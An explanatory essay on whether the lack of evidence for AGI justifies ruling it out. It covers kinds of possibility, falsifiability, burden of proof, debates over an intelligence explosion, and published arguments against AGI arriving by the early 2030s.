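# Whether the absence of evidence for advanced AI systems gives grounds to rule them out

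## What it means to say that an AI system can, will or cannot exist

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Researchers have tried to build such a system since the 1950s, and by most accounts nobody has succeeded. Current systems solve difficult mathematical problems and write sophisticated software, yet they still make basic logical mistakes and do not keep learning from new experience as people do. Given this record, some commentators dismiss AGI, and anything more capable, until somebody shows that it is possible, while others rule nothing out until somebody shows that it is impossible. Some think theory has already ruled out such machines, and some think their arrival is only a matter of time.

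The disagreement about whether AGI "can exist" is partly verbal, because two people arguing about it often have different claims in mind, and an observation that bears on one claim may not bear on the other. The same dispute arises over advanced AI in general, meaning any AI system well beyond those now built, whether or not it matches people at everything.

### Five claims

Someone who talks about the existence of AGI may mean any of the following:

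- An AGI system exists now.
- An AGI system could exist.
- An AGI system will exist by a stated date.
- An AGI system must eventually exist.
- An AGI system cannot exist.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to asserting that AGI exists now when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. He told a news conference that people will later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, instead predicts when AGI will arrive. In December 2025 he said it was five to ten years away, in May 2026 he expected it around 2030, and by October he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

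If an AGI system exists now, then one could exist, but a system that could exist may never be built, because it costs too much, governments ban it, or nobody tries the right design. The claim that an AGI system must eventually exist is therefore stronger than the claim that one could, since it rules out the possibility that nobody ever builds one. The claim that an AGI system cannot exist is the denial of the claim that one could, so exactly one of them is true, provided that "can" and "AGI" mean the same thing in both. The claim that an AGI system cannot exist is also stronger than the forecast that nobody will ever build one, which could be true even if AGI is possible. The absence of AGI today contradicts only the claim that an AGI system exists now, and showing that it counts against any of the other claims requires a separate argument.

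### Four kinds of possibility

The word "can" has several meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) illustrates with ten opening "cannot" sentences. No one can be both a bachelor and married, because of what "bachelor" means. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has yet built a plane that fast. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence rules him out. Arguments about AI use "cannot" in each of these four ways.

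Something is *logically possible* if it involves no contradiction. An AI system that runs as a program and correctly determines, for every computer program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever is logically impossible. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write a second program, D, that applies H to D's own code, runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D in either case, so H cannot exist, however powerful the hardware.

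Something is *physically possible* if it is consistent with the laws of nature. An AI system whose two halves, one on Earth and one on Mars, consult each other and agree within a second involves no contradiction, but relativity rules it out because a signal needs at least three minutes to travel between the planets. Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, points out that philosophers of physics usually define physical possibility relative to a particular theory. Nobody knows the final laws, and the two best theories, general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics, contradict each other, so strictly speaking no possible world satisfies both.

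Physical possibility is also a weak requirement. Quantum mechanics gives almost any outcome a probability above zero. In Gyenis's example, a partner asleep in bed might levitate above it two seconds later. In the same sense, a random number generator could print the complete code of any AI system that has a finite code. Gyenis therefore favours a stricter notion, which he develops from the work of the philosopher of science John Norton. Norton calls something empirically possible only if the actual evidence positively supports it. Calling AGI empirically possible therefore requires evidence in its favour, whereas calling it physically possible means only that it is consistent with the laws of some theory.

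*Practical possibility* covers what people could build with the means they have or could get. A chess program that looks up the best move in a complete table of all legal positions breaks no law of logic or physics, but there are more than 10^40 such positions and nobody could assemble the storage. These limits can change. The hour-long flight to New York is out of reach because existing planes are too slow, and a training run that no company could afford in 2015 may be routine now. "AGI cannot be built with present chips at a price anyone would pay" is a claim about practical possibility, and it could be true even if AGI were possible in every other sense.

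The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* defines something as *epistemically possible* if a given body of information does not rule it out. What is epistemically possible can therefore differ between people and change over time. For example, a laboratory's unreleased model might be an AGI system for all an outsider knows, while the staff who tested it may know that it is not.

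This last kind causes the most trouble because it does not imply any of the others. Whatever is practically possible is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible, but something can be epistemically possible and impossible in all the other ways. The encyclopedia's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A person who has seen neither a proof nor a counterexample can truly say that the conjecture may be true and that it may be false, although one of the two is mathematically impossible. A person can likewise say "AGI may be possible" and "AGI may be impossible" without contradiction. Both remarks reflect the limits of the speaker's information, and neither is a reason to think that AGI is possible.

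Philosophers disagree over whose information determines whether something "may" be true. The philosopher Ian Hacking imagined the mate of a salvage ship who makes mistakes in working from an old log and concludes that a wreck may lie in a certain bay, when a careful reading would have shown that it sank at least thirty miles further south. Hacking held that the mate's claim was false, even though nobody knew better at the time. If Hacking is right, evidence that a speaker could have looked up but didn't could show that the claim "for all we know, AGI could arrive next year" is false.

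### Why "there is" and "there is not" behave differently

An *existence claim* states that at least one thing of a given kind exists, can exist or will exist. A *universal denial* states that nothing of the kind does. In the simplest case, let A(x) stand for "x is an AGI system". The existence claim is then

∃x A(x), "there is an x such that x is an AGI system",

and the universal denial is

¬∃x A(x), which is equivalent to ∀x ¬A(x), "every x is something other than an AGI system".

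The two forms of the denial are equivalent because if no x is an AGI system, then each x is not one, and vice versa.

Suppose that someone examines a system *a* and finds that it is an AGI system, so that A(a) is true. This proves the existence claim, ∃x A(x), and refutes its denial, ∀x ¬A(x). If *a* turns out not to be an AGI system, this neither proves the denial nor refutes the existence claim, because x ranges over other things as well. Even a thousand such failures would prove the denial only if they covered everything in the range. Whether an incomplete list of failures makes the existence claim less probable is a separate question.

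Someone who opens every drawer in a kitchen can prove that there is no corkscrew in them. Nobody can rule out a kind of AI system this way, because the search would have to cover every system that anyone will ever build, in any country, by any method. The claim that such a system exists at some time and the claim that none ever will are logical negations of each other, but they differ in how evidence can settle them. One example would prove the first, while checking systems one at a time can never prove the second, because there is no end to the systems that would need checking.

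A survey of actual systems does not cover all possible ones, so failing to find a kind of system does not show that it *cannot* exist. An *existence proof* shows that a kind of thing is possible, either by an actual instance or by a construction that would produce one. An *impossibility argument* shows from theory that a kind of thing cannot exist.

| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
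|---|---|---|
| AGI exists now | One system | A check of every existing system, secret ones included |
| AGI could exist | One system, or a construction | An impossibility argument |
| AGI cannot exist | An impossibility argument | One system, or a construction |
| Someone will build AGI some day | One system | No observation, however long the wait |
| AGI must eventually exist | An argument that every course of events leads to it | No observation, however long the wait |
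| Someone will build AGI by the end of 2029 | One system in time | No such system on 1 January 2030 |
| A stated method will yield AGI within a stated budget | One success on those terms | A full trial that fails |

A deadline narrows the range of systems that a claim covers. People will have built only a finite number of systems by the end of 2029, so a search could in principle check them all. Naming a method also narrows the range, though less than it seems to. Anyone who predicts that larger language models will amount to AGI can respond to each model that falls short by proposing a larger one, unless the prediction also sets a budget.

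### Falsifiability and its limits

Karl Popper (1902–1994) built a philosophy of science on this asymmetry. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished scientific theories from other kinds by whether they make claims that some future observation might show to be false. "All swans are white" is such a claim, since one black swan is enough to refute it, and black swans were eventually found. No observation could refute "Unicorns exist" in this way, because not seeing a unicorn in one place never shows that there is none in another.

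By the criterion of falsifiability, "AGI cannot exist" counts as a scientific claim, but "Someone will build AGI some day" does not. Well-established science contains many universal denials. The conservation of energy, for example, rules out every perpetual motion machine. The engineer Eric Holloway rightly uses that example in *Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?* (Mind Matters, 2024) to dispute the saying that science cannot prove a negative. He then looks for a comparable barrier to human-like AI in ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles on which people scored about 85 percent and the best program 30 percent, and infers that the human mind is probably not an algorithm. But the conservation of energy applies to every machine anyone could build, whereas the puzzle scores applied only to the programs of 2024. Two years later, GPT-6 Astra needed on average 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than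 human solvers on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series.

Popper thought that unfalsifiable claims can be meaningful and useful, and that they can become testable. Copernicus's sun-centred system at first yielded no prediction that could have counted against it, but astronomers later found ways to test it. Bare existence claims can also become testable once somebody adds detail. The claim "There is another planet somewhere" could not have been refuted, and it would have given astronomers little help in finding one. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, worked out where that planet had to be, and found Neptune there in 1846.

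How a forecaster responds to a missed deadline also matters. Popper accepted changes to a failed theory if they led to new predictions that could also fail, but objected to changes that only shielded the theory. A forecaster who misses a date, names the obstacle and says what would show that engineers have overcome it has made a new testable claim. One who keeps moving the date back without a checkable reason is in effect claiming only that AGI will come some day. Hassabis has so far moved his date forward, and each version can still turn out to be wrong.

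None of this makes an unfalsifiable claim false, or even unlikely. Any world in which someone builds AGI by 2029 is also a world in which someone builds it by 2100, and a world in which someone builds it some day. So the probabilities must stand in the order

P(by 2029) ≤ P(by 2100) ≤ P(some day).

Adding a date to the claim that an AI system will exist makes the claim easier to refute, because the dated version rules out more possibilities. For the same reason, a date can't make the claim more probable, so the undated version is at least as likely as any dated one, even though no observation can refute it.

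The falsifiability criterion is itself disputed. Norton argues in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* that it admits some work that isn't science and excludes some that is. Psychics who offer to help the police make falsifiable predictions, so they count as scientists however often they fail. Archaeologists who record every trace of a site before builders level it, and then develop a theory of how its inhabitants lived, don't count because they can make no new predictions. Norton also uses a point about negation from the philosopher Carl Hempel. The statement "all electrons are spin one half" is falsifiable, but its negation, "there are electrons that are not spin one half", is not, since nobody can check every electron. Yet anyone who wonders whether the first statement is true is also wondering whether the second is. It would be odd to say that a researcher is doing science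 when considering whether AGI is impossible, but not when considering whether it is possible.

Norton proposes asking instead how well the evidence supports a claim. He cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which grades many of its findings on a scale of likelihood from "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1 percent) to "virtually certain" (at least 99 percent). He still finds some use for falsifiability as a warning sign. No observation could refute the idea of a force of nature that acts only in a parallel universe beyond our reach, but the idea is worthless because no observation could support it either. Observation can't refute the undated prediction of AGI, but progress in the laboratory can support it, and a convincing argument that AGI is impossible would refute it.

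### Which tasks, and at what cost

A single example can prove that something exists only if people agree on what counts as an example, and they do not agree on what counts as AGI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, shortly after Brockman had announced "the AGI era". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests. But the test's makers said that even a full score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzle worlds lack the open-endedness of the real world. Hassabis, meanwhile, listed continuous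 learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the things that AI systems still lacked. He and Brockman may well agree about what the systems can do and differ only over the word "AGI". Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the word's meaning has shifted since it spread beyond the technical literature.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this complaint into mathematics. He does not allow the statement "system A is AGI" to stand alone. It has to take the form

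AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B),

where T is a family of tasks, μ a probability distribution that says how often each task comes up, Π a measure of performance, and B a budget of computing power, memory, time, training examples and outside tools. Majumdar then lays down nine conditions. The one for breadth requires that, on a task drawn at random from μ, the system reaches a pass mark θ within the budget with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate that the judges will tolerate. For example, T might be the tasks that office workers in one country do in a year, μ their actual frequency, θ the standard of an average employee, B the employee's wage, and δ 5 percent.

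The verdict depends on the mix of tasks. A system that drafts contracts well but reads circuit diagrams badly would pass on a mix of contracts and fail on a mix of circuit diagrams. Smaller changes can also matter. If a system fails on 3 percent of tasks and the judges tolerate 5 percent, shifting a little over 2 percent of the weight to a task it always gets wrong raises its failure rate above 5 percent. Majumdar says this sensitivity holds for "arbitrarily small" changes, but his proof doesn't show that, because the shift has to be large enough to use up the margin between the system's failure rate and the tolerated rate.

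His criticism of definitions that leave the range of tasks open is stronger. If AGI has to solve every problem, it has to solve the stopping problem described above, which no program can do. If the range is narrowed until success is possible, the definition's meaning depends entirely on which tasks remain. "Human-level" is not much better on its own, because people differ from one another, use different tools, and fail at tasks such as large-scale arithmetic that machines do easily.

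A vague word can still have clear cases, so Majumdar goes too far when he concludes that claims about AGI without these entries are undefined and that forecasts of its date are category errors. If by 2035 one system did every job that people now do at a desk, and did it better and for less money, it would count as AGI on any entries that a reasonable person would choose, and a forecast that such a system would exist by then would have come true. Majumdar's own framework allows this, since he accepts a delimited class of task distributions in place of a single one. An existence claim about advanced AI still has to state what the system can do and at what cost, and the statement has to be more exact the closer a real system is to being a borderline case.

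### Absence of evidence, evidence of absence and burden of proof

*Absence of evidence* means that nobody has observed a sign of a thing, perhaps because nobody looked. *Evidence of absence* is an observation that makes it less likely that the thing exists. Whether a blank result counts as evidence of absence depends on the *detection probability*, the chance that the search would have found the thing if it were there. When a careful trial of a drug on thousands of patients shows no harm, the result is evidence that the drug is safe, because such a trial would probably have exposed a dangerous one. The lack of reported harm means very little if nobody has run a trial. Probability theory gives a rule for how much a blank result should lower one's confidence that the thing exists, and the detection probability is one of its main inputs.

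The lack of any agreed example of AGI is fair evidence that it does not exist now, because a company that owned an AGI system would have strong reasons to sell its services, and outsiders would probably notice. But nobody can inspect future systems, so this lack is evidence about whether AGI could or will exist only if we also assume that somebody would probably have built AGI by now if it were possible. Whether people see seventy years without AGI as evidence that it cannot or will not exist depends on whether they accept some version of that assumption.

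Without such a premise, it is a fallacy to conclude that AGI is impossible because nobody has shown that it is possible, or that it is possible because nobody has shown that it is impossible. Logicians call this fallacy the argument from ignorance.

The *burden of proof* is the duty of one side to give reasons before the other side has to answer. It is a rule for conducting an argument or reaching a decision, and it is not evidence about the world. When a criminal court acquits for lack of proof, it applies a rule that most people accept because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go, but the acquittal doesn't show that the defendant is innocent. In ordinary argument the burden usually falls on whoever makes a claim, whether that claim is "AGI is possible" or "AGI is impossible". Someone who makes neither claim doesn't have to prove either.

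## The view that unbuilt systems may be dismissed until someone shows they are possible

If the person making a claim has to support it, then anyone who predicts AGI has to give a reason, and others may ignore the prediction until then. The journalist Christopher Hitchens turned this into a maxim that whatever is asserted without evidence may be dismissed without evidence. On this view, people may dismiss AGI without proving it impossible, as long as nobody has given a good reason to expect it.

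### Russell's teapot

The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the best-known illustration in a 1952 essay about belief in God. He wrote that if he claimed a china teapot was circling the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to find, nobody could prove him wrong. But if he added that people therefore had no right to doubt him, they would rightly think he was talking nonsense.

Without some such rule, people would have to take an unlimited number of claims seriously. Anyone who can invent one teapot can invent a second in a different orbit. Likewise, for every imagined machine that will reward the people who helped to build it, somebody can imagine one that will punish them, and nobody could prepare for both. Probability theory supports the rule here. The probabilities of mutually exclusive stories add up to at most 1, so no more than a hundred of them can each have a probability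 of 1 percent or more. Out of ten thousand incompatible stories about the most powerful machine of 2040, at least 9,900 must be less than 1 percent likely.

However, this arithmetic counts against detailed stories, and "somebody will build AGI" is not one. It comes true if any story that includes an AGI comes true, so its probability is the sum of those stories' probabilities, which can be large even if each is tiny.

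People in 1952 also had a reason to dismiss the teapot beyond the lack of evidence for it. Potters make teapots on Earth, and nobody had yet put any object into orbit. People can't dismiss AGI on similar grounds, because some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it, though they may fail.

### Norton's account of possibility

Russell's rule concerns what to believe. *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists* (Norton, 2022) applies a similar rule to the word "possible", so that a claim counts as possible only if the evidence positively supports it. This theory underlies Gyenis's notion of empirical possibility. On this theory, possibility comes in degrees because evidential support does.

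People who want a yes-or-no answer about whether something is possible can set a minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.001, tossing a fair coin nine times without getting heads counts as possible (the probability is about 0.002), but tossing it ten times without getting heads does not (just under 0.001). Norton regards such cut-offs as optional and somewhat artificial.

Norton mainly argues against the idea that something is possible whenever nobody can rule it out. Nothing we know excludes levitating wizards in another universe that has no contact with ours. Norton adds that before the Apollo missions, nothing excluded mountains on the far side of the moon either. Both were epistemically possible, but only the mountains had evidence in their favour, since astronomers could see mountains on the near side and knew something about how they formed. Norton thinks that calling the wizards possible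 merely because nothing excludes them treats ignorance as a source of knowledge.

Norton's version of the position is more reasonable than demanding an actual example. He accepts that theories of gravity and stars gave good grounds for thinking black holes were possible, and that science includes many well-supported claims about situations nobody will ever experience. By this standard, supporters of AGI may call it possible before building one, but they need evidence that bears on the question.

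Norton doesn't discuss AI, but AGI looks more like the mountains than the wizards. Human brains are physical systems that do the tasks in question, and machines already do many of them. A sceptic can argue that this evidence is weak, perhaps because the remaining tasks differ in kind from those machines already do, but not that there is none. Where there is no relevant evidence, Norton writes that "prudence would dictate silence", rather than denial. For example, the result of a coin toss has no bearing on whether dinosaurs once lived, so relative to that evidence alone he would call their existence neither possible nor impossible.

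### Thorstad's argument against an intelligence explosion

The evidence is much thinner for a machine that goes from human level to a thousand times that level within months. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that something like this would happen. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better than them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the most careful case for dismissing this idea until its supporters produce better evidence. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, and disputes only what some people expect to follow AGI.

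Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis extraordinary. He defines it as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than humans. The philosopher David Chalmers, who defends the hypothesis, discusses a machine as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

Exponential growth may be too slow for this. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and doubling every two years would still take 20 years. Most supporters therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a fixed date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and reaches a thousand times its starting level before month 18, when it becomes infinite.

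Thorstad then applies a maxim that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". By "extraordinary" he means that a claim has a low *prior probability*, the probability it deserves before one looks at the specific evidence for it. The maxim then follows from a rule of probability theory:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false).

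Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises that probability to only about 1 percent. To reach even odds, the evidence would have to be about a thousand times as likely. Thorstad concludes that supporters must do more than show that explosive growth is physically possible, that nothing rules it out, or that a few considerations suggest it.

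He also gives four reasons to expect growth to slow down:

- **Good ideas become harder to find.** American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold.
- **One bottleneck can hold up everything else.** If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and cannot speed up the rest, the whole becomes only ten times faster.
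- **Resources and physical laws set limits.** The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across.
- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The last of these depends heavily on the choice of scale. Thorstad cites a finding that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. But the chess rating scale is logarithmic, and each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten. Linear growth in ratings therefore means exponential growth in the odds of winning, and the data do not show which is the better measure of intelligence.

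Thorstad next examines the two leading opposing arguments. Chalmers maintains that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who was not very different from an average person, helped to create the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it can't show that the pattern will last. He adds that the argument confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not invent the computer.

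Bostrom bases his argument on a formula in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence takes. Suppose a system does its own design work, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, dI/dt is proportional to I, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, dI/dt is proportional to I², and I becomes infinite in a finite time. The explosion therefore depends on the assumption that improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter.

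Bostrom supports this assumption by supposing that capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which broadly matches the history of computer hardware and software. Thorstad points out that the effort was not constant, since it took eighteen times as much research to keep the doublings going, and that doubling hardware is not the same as doubling intelligence. He thinks Bostrom's other scenarios, such as a single insight that immediately produces superintelligence, are either too modest to cause an intelligence explosion or simply restatements of the hope that one will occur.

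Thorstad says that none of this makes the singularity hypothesis physically impossible. He concludes that people should give it a low probability until its supporters make a better case. His wording is sometimes stronger. In the abstract of the 2022 working paper he called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", which he softened to "undersupported" in the published abstract. But he also writes in the published paper that "the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial". Only the low prior and the four reasons to expect a slowdown could justify that remark. The weakness of Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments can't, because a true claim can have bad arguments in its favour.

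### Is accelerating growth extraordinary?

The low prior is open to challenge. In a comment under *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum digest of the paper, one reader objected that growth has been speeding up for most of history, so the hypothesis that it will continue to speed up is not extraordinary. Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI made a similar point in May 2024 under another digest, Harris's *Summary* (2024). Thorstad replied to Sevilla that the fastest sustained growth anyone has observed is exponential, which means a constant percentage rate, and that the world has merely moved from slower modes of growth to faster ones. Ryan Greenblatt responded that moving to faster modes sounded very much like acceleration.

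Greenblatt has the stronger argument in that exchange. A series of steps, each faster than the last, is acceleration over the whole period, and there is good evidence for it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites work by the economist Michael Kremer on the past million years, during which the population's percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. If P is population and k is a constant, that gives dP/dt = kP², the same kind of equation as in Bostrom's model.

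But the pattern has already broken once. A famous 1960 paper extended the hyperbolic trend and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. The world has about eight billion people this year, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the number will level off at around eleven billion. Kremer's loop, in which more people produced more ideas, which fed more people, stopped working when richer families began to have fewer children.

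AI might close the loop again, because a company can copy software as soon as it can afford the chips. Ord sets out a model in which AI systems do the research that makes AI more efficient. With efficiency A and a fixed stock of computing power, it comes to

dA/dt = kA^(1 + λ − β).

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, measures how much additional researchers contribute after accounting for duplicated work. A fixed human workforce would give an exponent of 1 − β, which is too low even for exponential growth. AI researchers add λ to the exponent because each gain in efficiency also enlarges the workforce. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3 and growth is hyperbolic, even though each idea is harder to find than the last. If β is 0.9, the exponent is 0.9 and there is no explosion. Diminishing returns, Thorstad's best-documented obstacle,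 can therefore slow an explosion without preventing it. He accepts that they are not decisive and says they are only one of several reasons for doubt.

Ord is nonetheless cautious about such models. This one measures efficiency, not intelligence, it can hold only over a limited range, and growth towards infinity requires the time per round of improvement to shrink towards zero. Researchers who have studied the economic question disagree widely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites one analysis that gives even odds of "explosive growth" from AI, about ten times today's rate, by the end of the century.

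The historical reply therefore answers part of Thorstad's case by showing that accelerating growth does not deserve a low prior merely because it accelerates. It does not show that a low prior is wrong for a thousandfold rise in intelligence within months, because the historical acceleration took many centuries and was in population and the production of goods. The reply also depends on the assumption that AI can replace human researchers, so it cannot show that AGI is possible. Whether a claim is extraordinary depends on which past pattern one expects to continue, and Sagan's maxim does not help in choosing one.

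### Withholding belief and denying

"Nobody has shown that AGI is possible" describes the current state of the argument, and it would become false if somebody gave a good enough reason to think AGI is possible. A person can accept it and still withhold belief either way. "AGI is impossible" is a claim about what anybody could ever build, so anyone who makes it has the burden of proof. By Hitchens's maxim, an unsupported denial may be dismissed as freely as an unsupported prediction.

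In a 1958 letter, Bertrand Russell wrote that he ought to call himself an agnostic, because nobody could disprove the existence of the gods, but that for practical purposes he was an atheist, because he thought them no more likely than a teapot orbiting the sun. His practical atheism was a judgement of probability, which needs its own reasons. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) makes a related distinction between sceptics who deny that AI poses any risk and those who accept that it poses some but question how much.

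Dismissing AGI can mean withholding belief in it, believing that it will never exist, or seeing no need to prepare for it. The rule that whoever makes a claim must support it justifies only the first. The second requires evidence, and the third depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which is why courts and regulators set their own burdens of proof. The philosopher Gregor Betz similarly distinguishes a rule that accepts as possible only what someone has shown to be possible from one that accepts whatever no one has refuted.

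Probabilities make it easier to distinguish withholding belief from denial. A forecaster who gives AGI a 0.1 percent chance of arriving by some date is 99.9 percent sure that it will not arrive by then. To justify that confidence, the forecaster should be wrong only about once in a thousand forecasts of the same kind.

### Arguments against AGI by the early 2030s

Published arguments that advanced AI will not arrive soon often mix claims that something has not happened with claims that a specific obstacle would prevent it.

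In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues mainly from the absence of evidence. He writes that, sixty years after Good's essay, the record contains "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion, and infers that people should become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. But Good predicted an explosion once a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. If no such machine has existed, both Good and his critics would expect no explosion yet, so the record isn't evidence for either view.

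El Louadi also points to a possible obstacle, the rising cost of progress. Annual spending on AI research grew from 52 billion dollars in 2020 to a projected 250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on a standard multiple-choice test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Rising costs would be an obstacle, but this test is poor evidence for diminishing returns. Its scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

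*On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, an April 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also relies mainly on absence of evidence. It cites low scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and the lack of any visible effect of AI on productivity. The premise about the puzzles no longer holds. According to the test's makers, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025, and in November 2026 they reported 95.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

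Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the same forum, offers more obstacles. Bouchard's *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025) reports that about three-quarters of AI experts doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, which is an opinion about one method. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) argues that this method can't work because AI systems learn too slowly. DeepMind's program AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years of the video game StarCraft II to reach the top league. Even if a human professional had practiced for 23 years, a deliberately exaggerated estimate, the program needed more than 2,500 times as much experience. Bouchard adds that trying to make up for this with more training by trial and error would be hopeless, because merely repeating the growth in such training so far would take five times the electricity that the world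 now generates in a year.

Premises of this kind could support a denial, since they would explain why AGI stays out of reach, but these apply to only one route. The world's electricity supply did not quintuple in the year after Bouchard wrote, yet the models improved greatly, so developers must have found other ways to improve them. Bouchard also infers that systems which need so much data cannot adapt quickly to anything new. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 counts against that inference, though it does not show that training itself has become as efficient as human learning.

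In the same essay, Bouchard also argued from a lack of examples, asking why the trillions of words that language models had produced did not include one correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field. That premise no longer holds. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that they described its main ideas as "entirely generated by AI". In the same post he described AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in complexity theory from the late 1970s.

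Some of the obstacles remain. Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) lists six: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Two of them are also on Hassabis's list of what AI systems still lack, so he and Bouchard disagree mainly about how long the missing capabilities will take to develop.

Bouchard's confidence goes beyond the argument. The essay puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Yet Bouchard explains in a footnote on learning from video that the point is not that a solution within seven years is extremely unlikely, but that "we have no idea when it will be solved". That is a reason to withhold belief, but it does not justify a figure as low as 1 in 1,000. Suppose that AGI requires solutions to all six problems, that each has a one-in-three chance of being solved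 in time, and that solving one does not make solving the others more likely. The chance is then (1/3)^6, or about 1 in 730, which is already higher than Bouchard's figure. If one advance would help with several of the problems, as better generalisation probably would with data efficiency and reliability, the chance is higher still.

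## The view that nothing is ruled out until it is shown to be impossible

Someone who withholds belief in AGI has not ruled it out, and some people think nobody should rule out an unbuilt machine without an argument that it is impossible. They are trivially right in one sense, because anything our knowledge does not exclude is epistemically possible by definition. But the levitating wizards that Norton imagined in another universe are also possible in that sense, so anyone who thinks AGI deserves more attention than the wizards needs a further reason. Some people cite the enormous number of possible minds, and others cite the human brain. Betz's work on forecasting shows what can go wrong when forecasters leave out possibilities that nobody has verified.

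### The space of possible minds

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to asking what "AIs" will be like, because the question treats them as a single kind of creature. All humans share one brain architecture, which is a tiny part of the space of possible designs, and "AI" covers almost all the rest. Even if we consider only minds that a trillion bits or fewer could specify, there are about 2^1,000,000,000,000 of them. A claim that all of these minds have some property therefore has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one has it has that many chances to be true. He advises against saying either that all minds do something or that none do. *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, makes the same argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices, which give 2^1,000,000,000 designs.

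This view is a useful warning against generalising from a few cases. Someone who imagines being a machine, and concludes that every machine would act the same way, is generalising from one mind. Similarly, a finding that language models learn slowly covers only one family of designs.

But Yudkowsky's figure is a count of cases, and a count alone does not give a probability. If N designs each had the same independent chance p of having some property, the chance that at least one of them had it would be

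1 − (1 − p)^N.

If N is 2^1,000,000,000,000, the result is practically 1 even if p is only 1 in 10^100. This makes the argument feel compelling, but the cases may not be independent, and p may be far smaller than that.

The cases are not independent when one reason settles all of them. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^20, or 1,048,576, possibilities, so no mind can be sure of identifying a number between 1 and two million by asking twenty such questions. The claim that every mind fails at this is true, even though it has 2^1,000,000,000,000 chances to be false. Yudkowsky allows for such cases by restricting his claim to logically consistent properties, but people often disagree about whether a property is consistent. A sound argument that AGI is impossible would apply to every design, so the number of designs would not rebut it.

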